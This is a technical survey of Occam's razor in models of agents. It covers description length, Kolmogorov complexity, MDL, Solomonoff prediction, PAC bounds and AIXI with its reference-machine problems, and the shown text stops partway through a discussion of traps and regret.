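# Occam's razor as a basis for models of agents: description-length priors, AIXI and its bounded alternatives

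## Agents, programs and description length

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the observations. It is named after William of Ockham (1285–1349), an English friar and logician who held that an explanation should contain nothing the observations do not require. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) illustrates the principle with the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. Most people take these for the odd numbers and expect 9 next. The formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also fits all four numbers, but it gives 33 next. People choose the first rule because it is simpler. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a way to make "simpler" exact by counting the bits needed to write an explanation down. This count is the explanation's description length.

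AIXI is an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined around 2000. It considers every computable description of its world, gives shorter ones more weight, and then plans perfectly. No computer can run it, and it is not part of the world it models. The question is whether the same preference for short descriptions can be a basis for models of agents that have limited time to compute and are part of the world.

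### The loop between agent and environment

The theory divides everything into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which responds to them. At each step, the agent picks an action from a finite set, then the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for every history. An environment is a rule that gives a distribution over percepts for every history and next action. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues still build on these definitions in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), and note that a policy and an environment together fix a probability for every possible history.

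Here the next percept may depend on everything since the first step, so an environment can contain a chess opponent, or a trading partner who remembers how the agent behaved last year. Much of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains systems by reward, instead assumes that the next percept depends only on the current state and action.

Legg's example is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the number of heads is the observation, and the reward is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, the environment gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 after a guess of one and 1/4 after either other guess, whatever the history, so the best policy ignores the history and always guesses one. If each coin lands heads more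 than two-thirds of the time, a guess of two is better. An agent that does not know the bias in advance needs a policy that counts heads and adapts, so learning in this framework is one way a policy can use the history.

An agent's goal of collecting reward is ambiguous unless it specifies how much later rewards count. Legg compares an agent that earns 0.5 at every step with one that explores for ninety steps, earning 0.1 on average, and then earns 1 at every step after that. After 100 steps the steady agent leads by 50 to 19, but after 1,000 steps the explorer leads by 919 to 500. The usual remedy is to multiply each reward by a discount factor below 1 for every step of delay. Here the explorer comes out ahead once the factor exceeds about 0.991.

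### Codes and the scarcity of short descriptions

Description length requires a code, a fixed rule that turns objects into strings of bits and back. The theory uses prefix-free codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, assigns 0, 10 and 11 to the letters a, b and c. A reader can split 01011 only into 0, 10 and 11, so the codewords need no commas between them. If the codeword for c were 01 instead, 010 could mean either "ab" or "ca".

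Prefix-free codes obey the Kraft inequality. If the codewords have lengths l₁, l₂ and so on, then

2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … ≤ 1,

and for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality there is a prefix-free code with exactly those lengths. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) give a picture that makes this easy to see. Take the line from 0 to 1, and let each codeword own the stretch of binary fractions that begin with it. The codeword 0 owns the left half, 10 the next quarter and 11 the last quarter. A codeword of length l owns a stretch of length 2^(−l). No two stretches overlap, since a number in both would begin with both codewords and one of these would then be the beginning of the other. The stretches therefore add up to at most 1.

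In a prefix-free code, a one-bit codeword uses up half the available coding space, so short codewords are scarce. At most 2^l objects can have codewords of l bits or fewer in any such code, so at most one in 2^k strings of n bits has a description at least k bits shorter than itself. For a saving of twenty bits, that is less than one string in a million. Most strings therefore have no short description in any given code.

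The same inequality turns a code into a prior, that is, an assignment of probability before any data arrive. If each object gets the weight 2^(−l), where l is the length of its codeword, the weights sum to at most 1, as probabilities must. Each extra bit of description halves the weight. Conversely, any distribution P yields a code in which an object x takes −log₂ P(x) bits, rounded up. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats this correspondence as the formal basis for reading a measure of complexity as a prior. Grünwald insists that a code used this way must be chosen before seeing the data, because afterwards anyone can design a code that gives the observed sequence the codeword 1, and a short codeword obtained that way isn't evidence of anything.

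### Kolmogorov complexity

The most expressive code available is a general-purpose programming language, in which a program describes a string if it prints the string and halts. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed reference machine, a universal computer on which no valid program is the beginning of another. A string of a million ones has low complexity. The first million digits of π look patternless, but they also have low complexity because a short program can compute them from an infinite series. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because nearly all strings of that length do, by the counting argument above.

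K depends on the reference machine, but the invariance theorem states that changing the machine shifts K by at most a constant, which depends on the two machines and not on the string. For any two reference machines U and V, there is an interpreter, a program of some fixed length c that makes U behave like V. Placing it in front of any program for V gives a program for U that outputs the same string, so K on U exceeds K on V by at most c. An interpreter in the other direction gives the matching bound.

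The constant in the invariance theorem matters little for very long strings, but it can determine which of two short strings counts as simpler. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, the theorem does not settle which of two 100-bit strings is simpler. One can even build a universal machine that prints a chosen string whenever its input begins with 0 and runs the rest of the input as an ordinary program when it begins with 1. On that machine, the chosen string has a complexity of one bit. A shift of up to c bits in a string's complexity changes its prior weight by a factor of up to 2^c, so the theorem bounds how much the prior depends on the choice of machine, but that dependence can still be large.

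### Computable, limit-computable, tractable

No program computes K, but one can estimate K(x) by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This estimate never increases, and it eventually reaches the true value. But nobody can be sure when it has, because a shorter program may still be running and no general method can determine whether a program will halt.

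A function is computable if some program gives its value for every input and then stops. It is limit-computable if some program produces a series of guesses that converges on the value but never indicates when it has reached it. K is limit-computable but not computable. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) compare such a program to an algorithm that can be interrupted at any time for a provisional answer. They hold that an ideal of perfect agency must be at least limit-computable to guide practical research. A problem is tractable if some program solves it in time that is at most polynomial in the problem's size.

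A problem can be computable but far from tractable. A short program can in principle play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation, but the number of continuations multiplies with every move it looks ahead. K measures only the length of a program, not its running time.

### The two-part code

Minimum description length (MDL) is a method of statistical inference that Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards. In its simplest version one describes the data D in two parts, first a hypothesis H and then whatever the hypothesis leaves open. MDL chooses the H that minimises

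L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits and L(D|H) is the length of the data when one encodes them with its help.

Grünwald gives the example of a string of 10,000 bits that consists of 0001 repeated 2,500 times. Counting bits requires a concrete code, and a crude one is enough. The first bit indicates which of two kinds of hypothesis is used. In the first kind, there is no pattern, so the hypothesis states only the length of the string and the data follow literally. In the second, a block of bits repeats a stated number of times, and the data part lists the exceptions. It gives the number of exceptions, plus one so that zero has a codeword, and then the position of each in 14 bits. Whole numbers use a simple prefix-free code from Grünwald. To encode a number k, it writes as many zeros as k has binary digits, then a 1, then k itself in log₂ k bits, rounded up. The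 number 2,500 therefore takes 25 bits. The totals are as follows.

| Hypothesis | L(H) | L(D\|H) | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 30 | 10,000 | 10,030 |
| Block 0, repeated 10,000 times | 32 | 35,025 | 35,057 |
| Block 0001, repeated 2,500 times | 35 | 1 | 36 |
| The whole string as one block, once | 10,031 | 1 | 10,032 |

MDL minimizes the combined length of a hypothesis and its exceptions. "All zeros" is three bits shorter than the repeated block 0001, but leaves 2,500 exceptions to list. The last hypothesis fits perfectly, but only by copying the data into itself. If ten of the bits are flipped at random, the block 0001 no longer fits exactly, and listing its ten exceptions takes 149 bits, for a total of 184. The hypothesis that copies the whole string still fits perfectly and still takes 10,032 bits. MDL therefore selects the simple pattern and treats the ten flipped bits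 as noise.

When a hypothesis is a probability distribution, L(D|H) equals −log₂ P(D|H). Minimising L(H) + L(D|H) then maximises 2^(−L(H)) × P(D|H), which selects the most probable hypothesis given the data and the prior that the code implies. AIXI instead predicts with a mixture, which uses the same weights to average the predictions of every hypothesis the data has not ruled out.

The weak point of the two-part code is L(H), because the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. Grünwald describes later versions of MDL that remove much of the freedom in choosing this code for many statistical models. Practitioners also use narrower languages instead of general-purpose ones, so that they can always compute the shortest description. These languages can't describe some regularities concisely. For example, the block code above has no short description of the digits of π.

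### What a theory of agents can charge for

Most work in this field penalises the length of the agent's hypotheses about the world. AIXI is the standard example. Before it has observed anything, it considers environments and reward functions of lower Kolmogorov complexity exponentially more likely, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). In the game with two coins, "both coins are fair" is a short hypothesis. "Both coins are fair until round 1,000 and two-headed afterwards" must also specify the round and the change, and each extra bit halves its weight. AIXI's hypotheses describe its own stream of actions and observations. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which sets out a programme for a mathematical theory of agents, objects that scientists instead apply the razor to the equations for particles and fields, and that the same physics would be extremely complicated as a description of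 the colours on somebody's retina.

One can instead apply the description-length penalty to the agent's policy. A policy maps histories to actions, so it too has a shortest program. "Always guess one" takes a few symbols, and a policy that estimates the bias of the coins takes more. The length of a policy need not vary with the length of a world model. For example, the player who always guesses one has no model of coins but does as well as anyone can against fair ones.

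An observer can also use description length to explain another agent's behavior. Someone who watches a thousand rounds of the coin game could list the player's guesses, which would take about 1,600 bits. "The player always guesses one" is far shorter. "The player wants money and believes the coins are fair" is somewhat longer than that, and the extra bits are justified only if it also explains what the player does with other coins or in other games. An observer can use the same measure to compare agents. Meulemans and colleagues treat two agents as similar to the extent that their programs compress well together. If the agents are exact copies, describing the second adds only the few bits needed to indicate a repetition.

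## What a preference for short descriptions guarantees

The strongest guarantees for short descriptions concern prediction. A predictor sees a sequence one bit at a time and gives a probability for each next bit, and its predictions do not affect the sequence. Solomonoff's predictor weights every program by its length, giving shorter ones more weight. If a program can generate the sequence, the predictor's total error stays below a limit proportional to the length of the shortest program that does so.

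### Solomonoff's mixture

The definition in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, begins with a universal computer that takes its program from coin flips. The computer is a monotone machine, which reads input bits one after another and writes output bits that it cannot change later. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. Coin flips produce a given program p of l(p) bits with probability 2^(−l(p)), so

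M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs p that make the output begin with x. Each program in the sum ends at the bit with which the machine completes x, so no series of flips counts twice.

The probability of a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x). Suppose x is 010101. A short program that alternates 0 and 1 forever contributes to M(0101010). A program that breaks the pattern after six bits contributes to M(0101011), but it has to specify where the break comes, and the extra bits lower its weight. Both programs contribute to M(x), and the next bit rules one of them out. Some programs output x and then nothing more, so the probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than 1.

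### The error bound

Suppose a program p generates an infinite sequence x₁x₂x₃…, and no shorter program does. The bound on M's errors follows in three steps.

1. The program p contributes 2^(−|p|) to M at every step, where |p| is its length. However long the sequence gets, M(x₁…xₙ) therefore never falls below 2^(−|p|).
2. M(x₁…xₙ) is the product of the probabilities that M gave, one step at a time, to the bits that occurred. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the sum of −ln M(xₜ | past) is at most |p| ln 2.
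3. For any number a between 0 and 1, 1 − a is at most −ln a. Hence

Σ (1 − M(xₜ | past)) ≤ |p| ln 2.

Rathmanner and Hutter give this bound in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). For a sequence with a 100-bit program, the right-hand side is about 69. This limit covers the whole infinite sequence, so the probability M gives the correct next bit must approach 1. The first two steps also imply that someone who always guesses the bit with the higher probability under M is wrong at most 100 times. Each wrong guess means that M gave the correct bit a probability of at most 1/2, which at least halves the product, and the product cannot fall below 2^(−100).

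The sequence can also be random, generated by a computable probability distribution μ that has weight w in a mixture of hypotheses. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, state Solomonoff's result for this case. The squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones, summed over all possible symbols and all steps, have an expected total of at most ln(1/w). With the weight 2^(−K(μ)), this bound is K(μ) ln 2, which again comes to about 69 for a 100-bit description. The mixture's probabilities can therefore be wrong by more than 0.1 at no more than about 6,930 steps on average. Some of those steps may come late, since the error can rise again after it has fallen.

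Noise limits the accuracy of even a predictor that knows the true distribution. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that if this predictor makes finitely many errors, Solomonoff's predictor does too.

The guarantee weakens when only part of a sequence follows a rule. For example, every second bit might repeat the bit before it, while the other bits can be anything. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that M's error on the bits fixed by such a rule goes to zero. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) shows that for some computable rules the errors on those bits still add up to infinity. The sum of the squared errors is finite, but the paper's bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the program for the rule. A bound as small as 69 therefore does not automatically apply to a world where only part of what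 happens follows a rule.

All these results also assume that the predictor sees the correct answer after every guess. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* describes a sequence that repeats one unknown symbol forever, with a predictor that learns only whether its guess was right. The predictor may have to try every symbol in turn, so with an alphabet of 2^20 symbols it can make about a million errors before finding a symbol that takes only about 20 bits to specify. Agents that learn from rewards often aren't shown the correct answer either, and a bad prior can hurt them more than it hurts a pure predictor.

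### Keeping one hypothesis or all of them

Poland and Hutter proved that the predictions of MDL, which keeps only one hypothesis, also converge to the true probabilities, provided the true distribution is among the hypotheses. But their bound on MDL's total squared error is 1/w + ln(1/w), compared with ln(1/w) for the mixture, where w is the prior weight of the true distribution. If that distribution has a 100-bit description, the bound is about 10^30 for MDL and 69 for the mixture.

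An example from their paper shows that the larger bound is not just a weakness of the proof. It uses 1,024 hypotheses of equal weight, so each has a 10-bit description. One hypothesis, the true one, is that the sequence is ones forever. Each of the others is that the sequence is ones before a certain step and zeros from that step on, with a different step for each hypothesis, from the first to the 1,023rd.

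After any number of ones, the remaining hypotheses all fit perfectly and are equally long. A version of MDL that follows one of them has to break the tie. If it always picks the hypothesis that switches at the next step, it is wrong 1,023 times in a row. Poland and Hutter calculate the result for a milder version, which compares the best description of the past followed by a 0 with the best description of the past followed by a 1. These descriptions have the same length, so this version gives each bit a probability of 1/2 for 1,023 steps. The probabilities it gives to the wrong bit add up to 511.5.

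The mixture does better because it adds up the weights of the hypotheses that predict each bit. At the first step, only one hypothesis in 1,024 predicts a 0, so a 0 gets a probability of 1/1,024. At the next step it gets 1/1,023, and at the 1,023rd step 1/2. These probabilities add up to about 6.5. MDL does not use the fact that nearly all the other hypotheses agree about the next bit, and with N hypotheses of equal weight this can raise the error from about ln N to about N/2.

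How much this matters depends on when the errors occur. In another of Poland and Hutter's examples, the hypotheses are coins with slightly different biases and the true coin is fair. MDL's total error is again proportional to 1/w, but the individual errors are small and shrink roughly as 1/n after n tosses, which they consider tolerable in practice. In the switches example, the error stays at full size for about 1/w steps. They report later work showing that for independent, identically distributed data, the errors always shrink in the harmless way, as long as the prior gives little enough weight to its long tail of hypotheses.

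MDL remains attractive because it usually takes less computation. Poland and Hutter note that training a neural network with a complexity penalty roughly amounts to searching for an MDL hypothesis and then using it alone. Both methods require the true distribution to be one of the hypotheses, a condition called realizability. A universal class meets this condition if some program can compute the distribution, but it is a strong assumption for the small classes that practical systems use, and MDL can fail badly without it.

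### A guarantee for finite samples

Blumer and colleagues proved a different kind of guarantee in *Occam's razor* (1987), which does not need a universal machine or an infinite sequence. They used a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, now called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The learner receives m labelled examples, drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution, and looks for a rule that labels all of them correctly. The rule is approximately correct if it mislabels a new example from the same distribution with probability at most ε. The learner should find an approximately correct rule with probability at least 1 − δ.

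Suppose the learner finds a rule with a description of at most l bits, in a code chosen before it sees the examples. A rule whose error rate exceeds ε labels one example correctly with a probability below 1 − ε, so it labels all m correctly with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). At most 2^l rules have descriptions that short, so the probability that any bad rule among them fits all the examples is below 2^l × e^(−εm). This is at most δ when

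m ≥ (l ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For l = 100 and ε = δ = 0.05, the learner needs about 1,450 examples to be 95 per cent confident that any 100-bit rule that fits them all is right at least 95 per cent of the time. Doubling the permitted length to 200 bits raises the number to about 2,830.

A rule that memorises the labels of m examples needs about m bits. Guaranteeing an error rate below about 69 per cent would then take more than m examples, however large m is, so the learner has no such guarantee. A useful rule must be much shorter than the labels it accounts for, though it doesn't have to be the shortest. Blumer and colleagues showed that a learner that efficiently finds a nearly shortest rule consistent with its examples is an efficient PAC learner.

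Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990. For many classes of rules, if efficient PAC learning is possible, then an algorithm that finds short rules can do it. The result covers classes in which adding a finite list of exceptions to a rule gives another rule in the class. In their version, the length of the rule depended on the required confidence. Keinath-Esmail (2023) removes that dependence in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*.

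The proof of the bound uses only the number of rules. Short rules are useful here because there are few of them, so one that fits a large sample is unlikely to do so by luck. Any other list of 2^100 rules would work equally well if the learner fixed it in advance, even if the rules were very long in every familiar language. The bound therefore does not show that the world is simple, or that a short rule is more likely to be true than a long one. It also gives no guarantee if no rule on the list fits the examples. The same counting argument applies to policies.

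### Dependence on the reference machine

Like K, M depends on the reference machine. Changing the machine adds at most c ln 2 to the bound on total error, where c is the length of the interpreter in bits. A 1,000-bit interpreter therefore adds up to 693, which is negligible over a billion predictions but matters a great deal over the first hundred. Defenders of M reply that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. If a computable distribution generates the data, the predictions from any two machines almost surely converge to the true probabilities, and so to each other.

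Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, replies that this is much weaker than the claim that the two make the same predictions. On some individual sequences, two versions of M do not converge to the same predictions. For a fixed finite sequence, a suitable choice of machines can make the ratio between the probabilities that the two versions assign to it arbitrarily large.

The appeal to convergence is weaker still for predictors that a computer can run. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the underlying argument in 1963. Given any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence by computing, at each step, the probability the predictor gives to each possible next bit, and choosing a bit to which it gives at most 1/2. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns to predict it, so every computable substitute for M fails on some computable sequence.

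In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Neth uses this to connect two common criticisms of the theory. Defenders can answer the criticism that M is uncomputable by offering computable approximations, and they can answer the criticism that M depends on the machine by appealing to convergence. But different computable approximations do not always converge, so defenders cannot give both answers at once. Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to M for some choice of machine and some limit on computation. The advice to approximate M therefore rules out no computable predictor until someone has chosen the machine. For an agent with limited computing power, the language in which it measures length is an assumption about its world that needs its own justification.

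### Whether the argument is circular

M favours simple hypotheses and predicts well, but Sterkenburg has argued since 2016 that this does not show that simplicity makes for good prediction. He argues that M succeeds because of dominance, which means that M gives every hypothesis in its class some positive weight and so never assigns a sequence much less probability than the true hypothesis does. If total loss is the sum of −log of the probabilities assigned to what occurred, the mixture's loss exceeds that of a hypothesis with weight w by at most −log w. This bound holds for any positive weights, and its proof does not use description length. The argument for M is then nearly circular, because it assumes that some program generates the data and concludes that a predictor that includes every program will succeed.

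He also points out that the connection with length depends on how one writes M down. The coin that supplies the program's bits need not be fair. Suppose it lands 0 nine times in ten. A program of twenty zeros then has a probability of about 12 per cent, and a program of two ones only 1 per cent, so the longer program gets more weight. Yet across all suitable universal machines, biased coins yield exactly the same class of predictors as fair ones.

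One reply is that no prior can avoid favouring some hypotheses. There are infinitely many programs and their weights can add up to at most 1, so only finitely many can have a weight above any given level. All programs beyond some length must therefore have weights below that level. This argument is correct but supports only a very weak form of the razor, because a prior can still rank the first billion programs in any order. Sterkenburg answers that every predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, so a general recommendation of simplicity gives no guidance about which measure to use.

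He does defend a different argument for the razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a later paper in which he derives a justification from statistical learning theory, the field to which the bound of Blumer and colleagues belongs. He calls it "an honest epistemic justification" and stresses that it does not assume that the true or best hypothesis is simple. This avoids the circularity, since a learner can have good reason to look for short rules without believing that the truth is short. The 2025 paper nevertheless finds the razor's relevance to decisions obscure. The sample bound gives some grounds for that doubt, because it limits only how often a rule is wrong. A rule that is wrong 5 per cent of the time can still be wrong in the cases where mistakes do the most harm.

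### Shortest or weakest

Michael Timothy Bennett argues that length is the wrong thing to minimise. *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) defines a hypothesis as a set of basic statements from a finite vocabulary. Its length is the number of statements in the set. Its weakness is the number of possible fuller descriptions that include it, so a weaker hypothesis rules out less. A short hypothesis can rule out almost everything, as in his example "all things are blue crabs". In a formal example, the hypotheses {z} and {j, k} fit the data equally well. The first is shorter, but the second is weaker, because four of the six possible descriptions include it and only two include the first.

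Bennett proves that choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits maximises the probability of generalising correctly, if all tasks are equally likely. He then compared choosing the weakest hypothesis with choosing the shortest on binary arithmetic. Each task consisted of sixteen eight-bit strings, with four bits of input followed by the four-bit result of an addition or a multiplication. A program received some of the strings and constructed the weakest and the shortest hypotheses that fitted them. It then had to fill in one missing bit position in all sixteen strings, and a trial counted as a success only if all sixteen were correct. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of example strings.

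| Operation | Examples given | Success, weakest | Success, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The weakest hypothesis succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. The difference for addition with six examples is well within the margin of error, but with fourteen examples it is clear for both operations. The gap is smaller when partial success is counted. With fourteen examples of addition, the weakest hypothesis recovered 98 per cent of the strings on average and the shortest 91 per cent.

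These results count against choosing the shortest formula in this language, but they do not test program length. The hypotheses were equivalent to propositional logic formulas about eight bits. Such formulas have no loops or subroutines, so they could not state the general procedure for addition once and reuse it. The proof also depends heavily on the assumption that all tasks are equally likely, which makes every way of extending the known cases to new ones equally probable. A preference for short programs assumes instead that some extensions are more probable than others. Bennett acknowledges that another criterion can do better on selected tasks.

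Preferring weak hypotheses and preferring short ones are also less opposed than the title of Bennett's paper suggests. In a finite vocabulary, we can give weaker hypotheses more prior weight, and the Kraft inequality then guarantees a code in which the weakest hypothesis has the shortest codeword. An agent that minimises description length in that code chooses as Bennett recommends. His experiment is therefore evidence about which code to use, and it found that the obvious method of counting the symbols in a formula performed poorly in his trials.

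## AIXI: universal prediction joined to perfect planning

AIXI predicts the consequences of its actions with Solomonoff's mixture and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) begins with an agent that knows the probabilities governing its environment, so finding its best policy only requires calculation. Hutter then replaces these probabilities with Solomonoff's mixture and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. He argued that the result was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". In 2015 he and Jan Leike proved that an unlucky choice of reference machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy, including very bad ones.

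### The formula

A program q now stands for an environment. It reads the agent's actions and outputs percepts. For an agent with a lifetime of m steps that has reached step t, AIXI's next action is

aₜ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) Σ 2^(−l(q)).

The maxima run over the actions aₜ to aₘ, and the sums alternating with them run over the percepts eₜ to eₘ. The last sum runs over every program q that outputs the percepts e₁ to eₘ when it receives the actions a₁ to aₘ. "Arg max" means the action that gives the first maximum. *AIXIjs*, Aslanides's online introduction with demonstrations, gives the version for an unlimited lifetime, which multiplies the rewards by discount factors and lets m go to infinity.

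The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The innermost sum assigns a weight to each possible history, which consists of the real past followed by one imagined future, by adding 2^(−l(q)) for every program q that would produce it. A program that gets any past percept wrong contributes to none of these sums. The bracket contains the total reward in the imagined future. Each sum over percepts averages over what the environment might do at one step, and each maximum represents the agent taking the best action at that step, given everything it will have seen by then. The weights need not add to 1, because dividing them all by the same total would not change which action is best.

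Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 13. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−13), a ratio of 8 to 1, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. The agent can press a left or a right button. The left button always gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs. The right button always gives a reward of 0 under the 10-bit program and 1 under the 13-bit program.

With one step to go, pressing left earns 0.5 and pressing right earns 1/9 on average, so AIXI presses left. With twenty steps to go, pressing left throughout earns 10. If AIXI tries the right button first, it has an 8/9 chance of earning nothing on that step and then 9.5 from the left button. It has a 1/9 chance of earning 20 by continuing to press right. The average is about 10.7, so AIXI presses right.

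The two plans break even at eight steps, which is also the ratio of the weights. One more bit in the longer program would double both numbers. If that program had 30 bits instead of 13, the agent would need more than a million steps ahead of it for the test to be worthwhile. So in this example, description length determines how many future steps the agent needs before an unlikely hypothesis is worth testing. AIXI has no separate rule for exploration. *From AGI to ASI* explains that AIXI's expected reward already includes the value of finding something out.

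The same calculation works for goals other than reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories, but requires the function to be continuous, meaning that histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. Without this condition there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/n for first pressing a button at step n, and 0 for never pressing it. Whichever step it chooses, it would get more utility by pressing one step later, so no policy is best.

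### The sense in which AIXI is optimal

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by how well it does across all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones. The Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over the environments ν, and V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of π in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This sum is the policy's expected reward under the universal mixture. AIXI maximises that quantity, so it has the highest possible score by construction.

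*From AGI to ASI* states that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under this prior, though some agents earn more in particular environments. In the example with two buttons, an agent that presses right at its last step earns 1 if the 13-bit program is true, while AIXI earns 0.5. AIXI still does better on average because it gives that program a probability of only 1/9.

In the 2026 report, Legg, Hutter and their Google DeepMind colleagues still regard AIXI as a useful upper bound. They place it at the top of a scale of machine intelligence, a point that real systems can approach only from below. A specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on particular benchmarks, but they hold that AIXI eventually overtakes it as the range of tests broadens, if both have the same training data. They also concede that averaging over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that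 must be useful in this one, and that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice.

The measure gives less weight to more complex environments but does not penalize complex agents. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards after step 459 make up less than 1 per cent of the total weight. AIXI's moves for the first 459 steps could be listed in a finite table, though one too large to fit in the physical universe. An agent that followed this table and then acted arbitrarily would therefore score within 0.01 of AIXI.

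### What changes when prediction becomes action

A pure predictor can test all its hypotheses against every bit it sees, whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Both programs predict a reward of 0.5 for pressing the left button, so the odds between them stay at 8 to 1 however many times the agent presses it.

AIXI learns to predict the reward from its own policy, a property called on-policy convergence, but it doesn't necessarily learn what other policies would earn. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI doesn't converge to optimal behaviour in every computable environment, disproving an earlier conjecture that Meulemans and colleagues recount.

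Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how severe the problem can be with what they call a dogmatic prior. Suppose an agent has always followed some rule, and every hypothesis it considers gives a reward of 0.1 per step for obeying. The agent assigns probability w to the hypothesis that any deviation brings zero reward forever. Under its other hypotheses, deviating earns at most 1 per step. The expected reward for deviating is therefore at most 1 − w per step, which is less than 0.1 once w exceeds 0.9, so the agent obeys. Obeying produces no evidence about what a deviation would bring, so w stays the same and the agent keeps obeying, even if the true environment would give a reward of 1 for any deviation.

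For any computable policy and any threshold ε > 0, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow the policy for as long as the policy's expected reward stays above ε. Leike and Hutter construct it from an ordinary universal mixture ξ and an environment ν. This environment produces the same percepts as ξ while the agent follows the policy, and gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. The new prior is the mixture ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, which is still universal because it gives every computable environment a positive weight. While the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so the probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.1 this is 10/11, so a deviation has an expected reward of at most 1/11, and AIXI follows the policy for as long as the policy's expected reward stays above 0.1.

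The reference machine behind this prior can run any program written for the ordinary machine with about four extra bits. A change of that size adds only about 3 to the bound on a pure predictor's total error, but it can permanently fix an agent's behaviour. K has an invariance theorem, but Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have none. For instance, in a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third bit right, while random guessing would get half right. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem because a threat to later rewards doesn't affect its choices.

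They also describe an indifference prior for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. Its reference machine uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Averaged over all programs, the percepts no longer depend on the actions. Every policy is therefore optimal under this prior, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that both reference machines are unnatural, and the indifference prior needs a machine whose shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to derive one in 2010 from how easily universal machines simulate each other, and found that the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist. Requiring a short interpreter to and from some standard machine still leaves the problem of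 choosing the standard.

The results also affect the Legg-Hutter measure, which needs its own reference machine. If AIXI uses a dogmatic prior and the measure uses an ordinary one, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. If the measure uses a suitable machine, a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. The upper bound in *From AGI to ASI* therefore holds only relative to a particular reference machine.

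### Pareto optimality and traps

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property for any universal prior, and so for any choice of reference machine. The property does not guarantee good performance, however, because Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy has it.

The proof shows that no policy, however bad, is dominated across the class of all computable environments. Suppose a second policy gets more reward than the first in some environment. The two must then choose different actions after some history. The proof constructs another environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 at every later step if it takes any other. The second policy does worse there, so it does not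 dominate the first. Even if the first policy isn't computable, this environment is, and so belongs to the class, because its program only has to contain one finite history and one action.

The same kind of environment also rules out a useful bound on regret, the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the true environment from the start. For example, suppose that in one environment, going left at the first step gives a reward of 1 at every later step and going right gives 0, while in another the rewards are swapped. The first choice can't be reversed in either environment, so each contains a trap.

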